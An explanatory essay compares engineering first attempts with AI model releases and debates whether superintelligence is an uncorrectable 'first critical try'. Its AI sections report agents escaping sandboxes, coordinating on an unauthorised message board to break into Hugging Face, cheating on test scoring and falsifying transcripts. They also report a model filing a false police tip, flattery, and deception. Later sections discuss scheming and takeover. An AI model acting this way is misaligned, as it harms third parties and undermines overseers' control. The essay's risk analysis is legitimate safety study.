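When Apollo 11 made the first crewed lunar landing in July 1969, the main untried steps were the final descent, the landing and the takeoff from the Moon. Apollo 8 had already orbited the Moon, Apollo 9 had tested the lander in Earth orbit, and Apollo 10 had flown it to within about 15 km of the lunar surface. The crew could abandon the descent at almost any point and return to orbit, but the engine for leaving the surface had no backup.

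During Apollo 11's descent to the Moon, the computer raised alarms because it was overloaded. Its programmers had prepared for this, so it dropped the less urgent tasks and kept steering. The autopilot was heading for a crater full of boulders, so Neil Armstrong took over, flew past the crater and landed with less than a minute's fuel left. The astronauts then found that the switch they needed for the takeoff engine had broken off, and Buzz Aldrin used a felt-tip pen in its place.

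A fire during an Apollo ground test in 1967 killed three astronauts. NASA had calculated early on that the chance of a successful landing and return was below 5%. The agency's head feared that such numbers would do harm, and NASA stopped calculating them. Apollo's success seemed to justify that decision, and NASA kept the same attitude in its next programme.

### The Space Shuttle's first flight

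The Space Shuttle first flew on 12 April 1981 with two astronauts aboard. NASA had first flown its earlier crewed spacecraft without people, according to AmericaSpace's *‘When You Got Debts’* (2021). The Shuttle's controls were built for a pilot, so managers decided that an uncrewed flight would not test them properly (Dethloff, in *The Space Shuttle's First Flight*). Pilots had practised the landing five times in 1977 with Enterprise, a Shuttle that could not reach space. Nobody had rehearsed the launch or the return from orbit with the complete vehicle. The main safety margins were ejection seats and a backup computer. Dethloff also reports that tight budgets often led NASA to put off quality tests.

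When the boosters ignited, a pressure wave bounced back from the launch pad and shook the vehicle. Engineers had predicted the wave using calculations and scale models, but the Shuttle reacted more strongly than they expected (Wu and Zipay, 2021, *STS-1 Forward RCS Oxidizer Tank Subsystem Failure Assessment*). A strut holding an oxidiser tank in the nose buckled. *Nonlinear Dynamic Analyses of STS-1 Forward RCS Oxidizer Tank Structural Failure* (Oliveri and Wu, 2024) concludes that this failure could have destroyed the vehicle and killed the crew. The Shuttle also lost 16 heat-resistant tiles, and another 148 were damaged (NASA).

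The crew landed safely two days later, so these were level 1 defects. Engineers strengthened the struts and sprayed more water on the pad to absorb the next wave. John Young, who commanded the flight, said 25 years later that everything had worked and that he "was really surprised" (*The Ultimate Test Flight*).

The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the loss of the Shuttle Challenger in 1986, found that NASA's managers put the risk of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while its engineers put it at about 1 in 100 (Feynman, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*). NASA later used what it had learned in 30 years to recalculate the risk for the first Shuttle flight, and the result was 1 in 12, according to *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014).

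One successful flight provided little evidence about which of these estimates was right. If someone had considered 1 in 12 and 1 in 100,000 equally likely to be right before the flight, a safe landing would have lowered the probability of the higher estimate only from 50% to 48%, because a Shuttle with that risk would still succeed 92% of the time.

The Shuttle became little safer over its first 25 flights because nobody had dealt with the main causes of risk, according to *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011). *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011), relaying a newspaper account, puts the risk at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16. At those rates, NASA should have expected to lose two or three Shuttles in 25 flights. It lost one, Challenger, on the 25th. The chance of losing at most one was about a quarter, so the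 recalculated figures may be somewhat high, but the record doesn't contradict them.

Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the true risk before Challenger's last flight was about five times what a detailed assessment at the time would have predicted. There had been a warning, because hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the boosters on several earlier flights. Managers took the safe landings as evidence that the erosion was tolerable, which Feynman compared to taking comfort from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette.

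### Curiosity and Webb

The Curiosity rover weighed about 900 kg, too much for the airbags that had cushioned previous Mars rovers. In August 2012 a hovering rocket stage lowered it to the surface on cables, which nobody had tried before. Engineers could not rehearse the whole landing on Earth because gravity is stronger here and the air is much thicker. They tested the parachute in a wind tunnel, flew the radar on a helicopter and a jet, and simulated the rest. When some of the rover's motors were not ready for a launch in 2009, NASA waited two years for the planets to line up again. The landing worked, although flying stones probably broke one of the rover's wind sensors, which counts as a level 1 defect.

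The Webb telescope, launched in December 2021, had to unfold a 6.5-metre mirror and a sunshield the size of a tennis court on its way to a point no repair crew could reach. NASA counted 344 items that could each have ruined the mission if they failed. If each worked 99% of the time and they failed independently, the chance that all 344 worked would be about 3%. To raise that chance to 95%, each item could fail no more than about once in 6,700 attempts.

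Reaching that standard took time. Engineers unfolded the sunshield on the ground several times and found tears in it, and screws and washers came loose during a shaking test in 2018. Webb launched more than a decade late and cost about $10 billion. In space, controllers could pause between most steps, and did so when some of the sunshield's motors ran warm.

### Six conditions

These projects had several advantages in common:

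- **Known laws.** Engineers could calculate the main forces and energies from tested theory.
- **Testable parts.** They could try most components separately before combining them.
- **Close rehearsal.** They had practised something very similar to the real event.
- **Margin.** The project could survive some errors, or people could stop it partway.
- **Time.** They could wait until the system was ready.
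- **No opponent.** Nothing was trying to defeat their precautions.

Feynman explains that engineers usually test materials first, then components, then the complete engine, so most faults turn up while they are easy to isolate and cheap to fix. NASA designed the Shuttle's main engine all at once, so when cracks appeared in its turbine blades, the cause was much harder to find.

The table compares the six successes with three failures. It leaves out whether there was an opponent, because none of the nine had one. The ratings are rough judgements.

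| Project | Known laws | Testable parts | Close rehearsal | Margin | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago Pile-1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Worked |
| Trinity | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Worked, but level 4 harm |
| Apollo 11 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Worked |
| Space Shuttle | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Worked |
| Curiosity | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Worked |
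| Webb | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Worked |
| Hubble telescope, 1990 | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Level 2 |
| Ariane 5, 1996 | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Level 3 |
| Castle Bravo, 1954 | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly | Level 4 |

Hubble fits the list least well, because its builders had nearly everything that Webb's had, yet its main mirror was the wrong shape. The error was about two thousandths of a millimetre at the edge, enough to blur every image. The manufacturer had polished the mirror using a measuring instrument that it had assembled with one lens 1.3 mm out of place. Two simpler tests showed the error, but the manufacturer trusted the more precise instrument. NASA did not test the focus of the complete telescope before launch. Astronauts installed corrective optics in 1993, a repair that would not have been possible for Webb.

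The successes differ from the failures most clearly in how closely they were rehearsed, but this pattern partly reflects hindsight. After a failure, investigators can usually name a test that would have caught the fault, but before the TGN1412 trial, testing the drug in monkeys also seemed like a close rehearsal.

The ten developers' first attempts to land on the Moon are a fairer test because nobody chose them for their outcomes. All ten had known physical laws, testable parts and no opponent, yet five lost their spacecraft. New rockets have the same three advantages, and about half fail on their first flight. Those conditions are not enough to ensure success, so the remaining explanations for much of the difference between projects are rehearsal, margin and time, along with skill, money and luck.

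Six famous successes cannot show how reliably projects succeed when they meet all six conditions. If 100 projects had met the conditions and 40 had failed, it would still be easy to pick six successes from the other 60. Even a random sample of six projects would contain no failures about 9% of the time if the true failure rate were one in three.

These cases provide the least evidence about the last condition. Hardly any of the projects in the records of rockets, chips, drugs and structures had an opponent, so their failure rates cannot show how much worse engineers would do against one. An AI system would be such an opponent if it hid its goals from its developers and behaved well in tests in order to be deployed.

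## AI systems on first release

Four AI developers released 17 major models in 2025, and between three and five of those models needed a rollback, an urgent fix or a public correction within a month of release. The developers repaired those faults quickly. The most serious failure of 2026 happened during an internal test, and the developer took more than a week to notice it.

This section treats the public release of a new model as a first attempt. An update to an existing model is weaker evidence about how often first attempts work, as is the flight of a redesigned rocket.

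### Faults that users found

Microsoft opened Bing Chat, a search chatbot that ran on an OpenAI model, to a limited group of users on 7 February 2023. In long conversations it insulted people, made threats and declared its love for a reporter. Microsoft said that chats of 15 or more questions could make it depart from the intended tone, and ten days after launch the company limited each conversation to five questions. Someone using an early test version had complained about its rudeness on a Microsoft forum in November 2022, so Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, was too generous when he told The New York Times that nobody could have discovered such behaviour in a laboratory. This was a level 2 failure because Bing Chat could no longer hold the long conversations Microsoft had planned.

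On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the fault was clear by Sunday 27 April. The company changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

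The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model in training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. OpenAI had no pre-release test for flattery, and the update did well on its general tests. A trial with a small number of users also went well, but such trials partly measure thumbs-up ratings, so this one had much the same weakness as the training. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the good ratings, a mistake similar to one made by the maker of Hubble's mirror.

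The withdrawal makes this a level 2 failure. Families have since sued OpenAI over suicides that they blame on GPT-4o. Those cases mostly concern months of use rather than this update, which lasted a few days. If the families are right, the model as a whole belongs at level 4.

As with drug trials, even good tests will miss rare faults that show up once many people use the product. If a fault appears in one conversation in 100,000, testers who have 10,000 conversations will probably miss it, but 500 million users who have one conversation each will encounter it about 5,000 times.

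xAI's chatbot Grok failed more publicly. On 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks on the social network X. xAI said that a code change, separate from the underlying model, had restored old instructions that made the bot imitate the posts it was answering, including extremist ones. The change was live for 16 hours before the company turned off the bot's replies and removed the code. This was also level 2. Two months earlier, after an unauthorised edit made Grok bring up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations, xAI had promised stricter checks on changes to its instructions.

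### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, could find and exploit security flaws. The agents escaped their isolated test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

Three outside researchers examined the incident for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately had used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Some recognised that the attack went beyond their task but took part anyway. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and their main motive seems to have been to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.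 About 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated contained small falsifications by the agents.

The attack could not have improved the agents' scores. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most of them had already found the right answer by cheating but believed the scoring would also check how they had found it, which OpenAI's version did not do.

OpenAI had early warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using the internet without permission. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the staff who dealt with it did not know about the message board. They happened to erase the board while rebuilding the affected system, and an agent set up a new one on the day the rebuilt system was ready.

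OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July, and an OpenAI security alert went off on 19 July. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports that OpenAI realised its agents were responsible when it asked for some credentials to be cancelled and learned that they already had been.

The damage was limited. The news site The Record reports that Hugging Face found unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the public models it hosts. Still, the agents had gained control of important systems at a company that had no part in the test. Hugging Face had to replace credentials, tighten access to its systems and call in outside investigators, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). This puts the incident at the low end of level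 4, although nobody was injured.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It locked away the model mainly responsible and later said it had paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks to improve security and monitoring.

This case would not appear in a count of releases, because the model mainly responsible was never meant for the public. The FAA's count of rocket failures similarly leaves out explosions on the pad before liftoff. Estimates of AI risk should include harm done before release, because a developer may use its strongest models internally for months.

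### Unauthorised actions by Claude

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four similar but smaller failures, in which its Claude models gained access to outside organisations' systems. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. One case, involving an early version of a model, occurred in January 2026, but Anthropic did not discover it until August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

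The mistake about the simulation explains only part of this behaviour. When researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm was more likely and still attacked. However, Anthropic notes that each incident involved a single copy of Claude, that it never hid its actions or left its assigned exercise, and that it sometimes tried to stop.

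The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had similar trouble with Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 test runs (21%), the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally released models were off, so 21% is not an estimate of how often customers would see such behaviour.

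In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further cases on real websites, some run by US government agencies. For example, Claude submitted sensitive forms it should not have submitted and worked around restrictions on data. Anthropic called the effects minimal.

In one case, Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a model that had been on sale for about nine months, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July the model submitted a false tip about a real unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, 72 days later. The police heard about it in October. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the website had marked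 the tip as spam and never forwarded it.

The false tip is level 1, because it did no substantial harm and Claude could still do its job. But the severity scale does not record near misses, and a more convincing tip could have misled detectives or got an innocent person arrested.

Anthropic is changing Claude's training to make such behaviour less likely. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also describes a new automatic monitor that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person.

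### Releases that developers stopped or withdrew

Tests sometimes reveal a problem before release. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond its assigned tasks without checking back. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, adds that people had expected it to be much better at working without human help. Since nobody outside OpenAI could use the model, it was not a failed first attempt and a count of releases leaves it out, even though the case is some of the best evidence that pre-release tests can work.

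In June 2026, Anthropic disabled Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone after the models had reached customers. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that the company was responding to a White House directive against use by foreign nationals. According to ChatAI's *Anthropic Shuts Down New AI Models After U.S. Government Imposes Restrictions* (2026), the government had warned of a reported *jailbreak* in Fable 5, a way of getting the model to ignore its safeguards. The suspension was a level 2 failure, although a government order caused it and the reported jailbreak alone might not have.

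| Case | How long the fault lasted or went unnoticed | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat, 2023 | 10 days from launch to new limits | 2 |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | About 3 days from first rollout to recognition | 2 |
| Grok, July 2025 | 16 hours until removal | 2 |
| Attack on Hugging Face, 2026 | 8 days from break-in to OpenAI's alert | 4 |
| Claude's false police tip, 2026 | 72 days until discovery | 1 |
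| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Found before release | None |

Developers noticed faults in public products fastest, probably because millions of people were using them and complained. In internal tests, only the developer's staff were likely to notice faults, and they had more transcripts than they could read.

### How many releases needed a correction

The next table counts the major general-purpose models that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI released in 2025, the latest complete year. It includes new version numbers in each company's main series, leaves out smaller and specialised models, and counts models released together as one. A release counts as a clear case if the developer had to reverse a change, make an urgent fix or publicly correct the product within 30 days.

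| Developer | Releases | Clear cases | Doubtful cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1, o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 | GPT-5 | None |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 | None | Opus 4.1 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0, Gemini 2.5, Gemini 3 | None | None |
| xAI | Grok 3, Grok 4, Grok 4.1 | Grok 3, Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 |

GPT-5 seemed much less capable on its first day because of a fault in the component that chooses which model answers each question. xAI removed an instruction for Grok 3 to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. It also corrected Grok 4, which had been looking up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. Opus 4.1 and Grok 4.1 are doubtful cases. Faults in Anthropic's servers made Opus 4.1's answers worse, and Grok 4.1 praised Musk absurdly in posts that Musk blamed on manipulative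 users.

There were 3 clear cases among the 17 (18%, with a 95% interval from 5% to 40%). Including the doubtful cases raises the count to 5 of 17 (29%, with an interval from 12% to 53%). Two of the three clear cases were xAI's, so the rate for the other developers was 1 in 14. None of the five cases was worse than level 2.

The choice of what to count matters at least as much as the small sample. The two best-known failures of 2025 are excluded because they came from updates to existing products. OpenAI said it had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If the April update, which it withdrew, was among them, the failure rate is 1 in 5, with an interval from 2% to 63%. Outsiders can't calculate this rate for every product because developers don't announce every update. OpenAI didn't announce the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

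The count would also miss any fault that a developer fixed quietly. But if every jailbreak counted as a fault, the rate would be close to 100%. AISI reported in December 2025 that every system it had tested had jailbreaks that worked across a wide range of harmful requests.

### Incident databases and system cards

Public databases such as the AI Incident Database collect reports of harm from AI, mostly from the press. They can show that a kind of failure has happened and help researchers find similar cases. Because they list only failures, they cannot give a failure rate, and they miss failures that nobody has noticed or disclosed. Claude's false tip, for example, could not have appeared in such a database until Anthropic made it public.

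Reported incidents may rise only because developers are looking harder. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six more cases and introduced an internal process for reporting them (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). During training or testing, the models had tried to hide mistakes, made up data and acted without permission (Hürriyet Daily News, *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*). More disclosures of this kind would make the record look worse even if the models were improving.

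A *system card* is a developer's report on the tests it ran before releasing a model. It can show what the developer knew at the time and whether the model did better than an older one on the same test. For example, OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model resists jailbreaks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. But a system card cannot show a fault that nobody tested for, such as GPT-4o's flattery, and the developer chooses which results to publish.

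Independent investigations can go further if the investigators have enough access. The Decoder, a news site, reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search training data for similar incidents. To investigate the Hugging Face attack, Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI's offices and more than a thousand transcripts. They relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the data, but the agents were often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. The investigators admitted they worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future.

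### Two readings of the record

People who expect advanced AI to go badly can point out that almost every release has had faults its tests missed. Developers have also struggled to eliminate whole types of fault. The checks xAI promised in May 2025 did not prevent the July failure, and OpenAI's agents rebuilt their message board as soon as they could. OpenAI increased its alignment training after the Hugging Face attack, but two months later GPT-6.1 Astra failed its alignment tests. OpenAI said in September that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep advancing at full speed for much longer.

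Optimists can reply that people survived every one of these failures and developers repaired most of them. OpenAI added a test for flattery after the GPT-4o update, and its tests stopped GPT-6.1 Astra before customers could use it. OpenAI had also slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra for more safety testing, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Engineers made rockets and bridges more reliable in the same way, by testing them and correcting failures.

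Both readings fit the evidence because they concern different levels of severity. Level 1 faults are nearly universal, level 2 failures affected perhaps a fifth of major releases, and level 4 failures have been rare. METR (2026) found a similar contrast in June. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions, but METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. The Hugging Face attack a month later was far more serious than most earlier cases, but the agents still appeared to be trying to pass a test.

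Survival so far is weak evidence that the next release will be safe. With no catastrophes in 17 releases, the 95% interval for the rate of catastrophe still extends to about 14%. Adding older and smaller models would narrow the interval, but those models were less able to cause a catastrophe. No record could include a failure that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to compile it. Survivors would have recorded a lesser disaster, such as an AI system killing thousands of people by acting against its developers' intentions, so the absence of any is mildly reassuring.

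The evidence that developers can correct their mistakes is stronger, but in every case here the developer could still switch off or replace the system once someone noticed the fault. That might not be true of far more capable systems.

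## Whether an AI deployment can be a first attempt without correction

If an AI system could overpower its developers and chose to, they would get no second chance. Most of the critics discussed here accept this part of Yudkowsky's argument but disagree with him about how much developers can learn from weaker systems beforehand. Small differences in how much they learn matter a great deal. In an invented example below, the risk of disaster falls from 65% to 10% if earlier systems reveal 99% of the fatal faults instead of 90%.

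### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky set out his case in May 2026 in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. It has four steps:

1. Developers can experiment safely only on AI systems that are too weak to overpower them.
2. A system that could overpower them differs from the others for that very reason, so the experiments may not show how it would behave.
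3. Developers may plan to repair the system after deployment, but the means of repair can fail too.
4. They may recover from many smaller mistakes and still be unable to recover from the largest one.

So developers have to get the dangerous system right without ever testing it in the conditions that matter.

An AI that is too weak to take over will know this if it reasons correctly, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do if it could. Yudkowsky compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion. The person doesn't have to get smarter between the two loans, only notice that the larger sum is worth stealing. Yudkowsky expects the gap between tests and reality to be much wider for AI than it was for Mars Observer, whose engineers knew the relevant physics almost exactly and still lost the spacecraft.

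His example of a failed repair is Viking 1, where a software update made all further updates impossible. He compares such repair channels to an aircraft's wings, which hold it up but do not make it weightless. A capable AI system poses an extra danger because it might deliberately interfere with its developers' ability to shut it down or retrain it.

Yudkowsky argues that a project can be unrecoverable even when its parts are recoverable. He uses the example of a new shoe company, which can redesign a bad shoe many times but usually can't start again once the money runs out. He gives a similar answer to people who expect AI to improve gradually, noting that the Germans crossed into France in 1940 one unit after another, and France still had no time to rebuild the Maginot Line.

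Yudkowsky denies ever saying that developers should work everything out from theory, or that they can learn nothing from weaker AI. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a defence of the book he wrote with Soares, says that the book's core case holds even if AI capabilities grow fairly slowly.

The weak point is the second step, because every new situation differs from earlier ones and most differences are harmless. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, made this objection to an earlier version of the argument, in a reply he repeated under Barak's review of the book. A machine that works in America usually works in Australia too. Yudkowsky thinks it would be absurd to expect the change to superintelligence to be that small, but his historical examples cannot show how large it would be.

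Steven Byrnes, who mostly agrees with Yudkowsky, adds that having only one try doesn't make failure likely. Both sides in a war get only one try, and often one of them wins. Germany's plan for getting past the Maginot Line, for example, worked the first time.

### Four kinds of decisive advantage

Carlsmith counts any action, even a sip from a new bottle of water, as a critical try if it relies on an assumption that would be fatal if false. The important thing is the chance of failure, which may not depend on the developers' skill. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that a new AI is *scheming*, or pretending to share their goals in order to gain power later. Their training method may never produce schemers, in which case they will be safe even if they are careless, and the 10% reflects only their uncertainty. Deploying the AI would still be a frightening gamble, because they couldn't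 tell beforehand whether their method produces schemers.

Carlsmith makes the idea more precise by looking for the point at which AI gains a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning that it could kill or disempower all humans if it tried. From then on, people's safety depends on the AI choosing not to try. Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds of advantage.

| Kind | What AI could do | How people might prevent it |
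|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent could take over without help from other agents | Spread power widely and keep defences strong |
| Coordination | Several agents could take over by working together | Stop agents from coordinating, and rely less on AI to guard against other AI |
| Short-term correlation | Many agents could disempower humans by seeking power at about the same time, without coordinating | Very hard, because cutting off communication is not enough |
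| Long-term correlation | The same could happen over a longer period | Notice and stop each attempt before the next one |

Using several powerful AI agents to guard against a dangerous one prevents any single agent from taking over, but creates a risk that all of them will take over together. The attack on Hugging Face, in which hundreds of agents cooperated through an unauthorised message board, suggests that stopping agents from coordinating will take real effort. Even agents that never communicate could act at about the same time if a war or a natural disaster gave them all an opportunity.

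There may be no single moment when the danger begins. One system might have a 5% chance of taking over if it tried, the next 20% and the one after that 60%, and developers might not know any of these figures. Carlsmith thinks people should try to prevent any single AI from ever being able to take over, which would remove the most familiar kind of first critical try. But if development continues unabated, Carlsmith expects that some group of AI agents will eventually be able to take over if they coordinate. Premise 2 is therefore less clear-cut than in Yudkowsky's version, but nearly as worrying.

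### Learning from weaker systems

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, accepts in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that developers must succeed on the first critical try, but he expects them to learn a lot from experiments and failures before then. For example, researchers can build small models of alignment failures and study how an AI might fake good behaviour before any AI does so dangerously.

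Christiano also doubts that the dangerous system will differ drastically from earlier ones. Developers can keep training an AI as its abilities grow, so they never have to take methods developed on a weak system and apply them directly to a much stronger one. He also thinks an AI could not easily hide its abilities while waiting for a chance to take over, because training favours systems that do impressive things. This is a good argument against hidden abilities, but an AI could still do excellent work for years while secretly planning to betray its developers.

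Christiano concedes that developers might not use what they could learn. Engineers usually solve a technical problem because their product won't work until they do. Companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so they may not have to solve it until it is too late.

Sam Marks, another alignment researcher, replied to Yudkowsky's post in similar terms. Marks thinks there is some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe at each level of AI capability, and that people can change that chance substantially by preparing with weaker systems. For example, they can use those systems for alignment research or to strengthen the world's defences. How much this helps depends partly on how much time they have and how closely the weaker systems resemble the stronger ones. Marks complains that Yudkowsky describes ways such preparation can fail but rarely discusses the best reasons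 to expect it to work.

Ryan Greenblatt concluded in the same discussion that both sides accept that lessons from weaker systems will carry over to some extent, but disagree about how much. He found nothing in the post that would settle the disagreement. His assessment seems right. Yudkowsky's supporters reply that he has always asked whether developers will learn *enough*, which is a fair defence of his position but doesn't establish how much will carry over.

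### Whether warnings would come in time

*A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* led to a long argument about warning signs. A reader quoted an example from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, in which people test whether their co-worker Bob would make a safe dictator by first letting him run a town. Bob may behave well only because the townspeople could still throw him out.

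Barak replied that there will be many Bobs. AI systems already do short coding tasks, and later ones will do the work of an intern, then an employee, then a manager, long before anyone lets them run anything like a country. Disaster could come without warning only if all of these systems hid their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks. Barak thinks this is very unlikely and expects a series of increasingly large failures first.

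According to Barak, having many copies should also help, because some would probably get caught. Suppose that 1,000 copies of an AI are waiting for a chance to escape, and that each has a 1 in 500 chance of trying too early. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reveals the plan is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. But copies of the same model may make the same decisions. If all 1,000 always decide the same way, the chance is only 0.2%.

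Greenblatt describes a case where the warnings would help little. Suppose that AI systems can reliably hide their intentions once they reach a certain level of ability, but can take over only at a much higher level. Researchers could catch schemers only below the first level, but their methods would have to work on systems all the way up to the second. The schemers they caught might also be unusual, because they would be the ones bad at hiding. Greenblatt calls this case relatively pessimistic but plausible.

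One of Barak's co-authors on a paper about scheming noted in the same thread that AI systems are getting better at recognising tests, and that developers train them against the misbehaviour they find. The observed rate of misbehaviour could therefore fall to zero, which would look like progress, while the underlying problem remained.

Small steps reduce the danger only if each one provides information about the next. Byrnes illustrates this with the fear that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Someone worried about a large bomb would learn little from first testing bombs a tenth and then a fifth as powerful. Physicists in the 1940s relied on a calculation instead, and nobody has a comparable one for AI.

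A commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that the AI would face a first attempt of its own. If it failed, people could learn from the failure, which is a reason for hope. But if nobody noticed, the AI could try again. The commenter also worried that a few clumsy attempts might convince people that the danger was small.

### How much risk remains

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that an AI design has *n* faults, any of which would be fatal in a system able to take over. Weaker systems reveal each fault with probability *s*, independently of the others, and developers fix every fault they find. The chance that at least one fatal fault remains is then

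1 − *s*^*n*

| Share of fatal faults revealed | Risk with 1 fault | Risk with 3 faults | Risk with 10 faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 88% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 10% | 27% | 65% |
| 99% | 1% | 3% | 10% |

Two people who agree that weaker systems will reveal 90% of the fatal faults could still put the risk at 10% and 65% respectively, because they disagree about how many faults there are. If there are none, as Carlsmith thinks possible, the risk is zero no matter how little the weaker systems reveal.

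Faults found in weaker systems must also be repaired. Suppose there are ten fatal faults, and weaker systems reveal each one independently with 99% probability. If every repair works, the chance that at least one fault remains is about 10%. If each repair has only a 90% chance of working, the chance of fixing each fault is 0.99 × 0.9, or 89.1%, and the chance that at least one remains rises to about 68%.

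The faults may not be independent, either. Suppose an AI can sometimes recognise tests, and that this hides either all ten faults or none. If there is a 90% chance that developers see them all, the risk is 10% instead of 65%. However, developers would get less warning in the bad case, because they would find nothing wrong and might conclude that the system was safe. With independent faults, they might find nine, which would suggest that there could be a tenth.

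### More than one critical try

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines "first" and "critical" separately in a comment on Yudkowsky's post about the "first critical try". He calls a try critical if failure would be unacceptable, and first to the extent that it differs from earlier tries in ways that matter. If astronauts fly to the space station in a capsule identical to ten that have already made the trip safely, the flight is critical for them but hardly a first try.

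Kokotajlo expects the dangerous AI deployment to involve both a new design and conditions that differ from testing. Developers usually combine several changes in a new model, and in rocketry even minor design changes have caused major failures. Unlike a rocket, an AI may also be able to tell a test from real use. An AI that runs a whole research programme will also come across ideas it never met in testing, which might change its goals.

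People can make a first deployment attempt less critical by adding layers of monitoring or by rewarding AI systems for cooperating. Running realistic tests beforehand can also make it less of a first attempt, provided the AI can't tell that they are tests.

Kokotajlo also expects more than one critical try, because each generation of AI will help to build the next. Kokotajlo would guess a two-thirds chance of success for a single try if the people running it were as optimistic as usual. Two independent tries with those odds would both succeed 44% of the time. Allowing for secrecy, poor understanding and competition between companies, Kokotajlo puts the chance of failure at 80% or 90% on current plans, and somewhat lower overall because governments might agree on rules. These estimates are one forecaster's judgements and build on the two-thirds guess.

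Barak is more hopeful because developers who do their job well should make each generation better aligned than the last. The risk should then shrink with each generation, but it has to shrink quickly to keep the total low. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each generation has a 10% chance of causing an irrecoverable disaster. Over ten generations, the total risk is about 65%. If the risk instead starts at 10% and halves each generation, the total stays below about 19% however many generations follow.

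A slow decline would not be enough. If the risk is 1 in 11 for the first generation, 1 in 12 for the second, 1 in 13 for the third and so on, the chance of avoiding disaster for ten generations is

(10/11) × (11/12) × … × (19/20) = 10/20

or 50%. After 90 generations it is 10%, even though each generation was safer than the one before.

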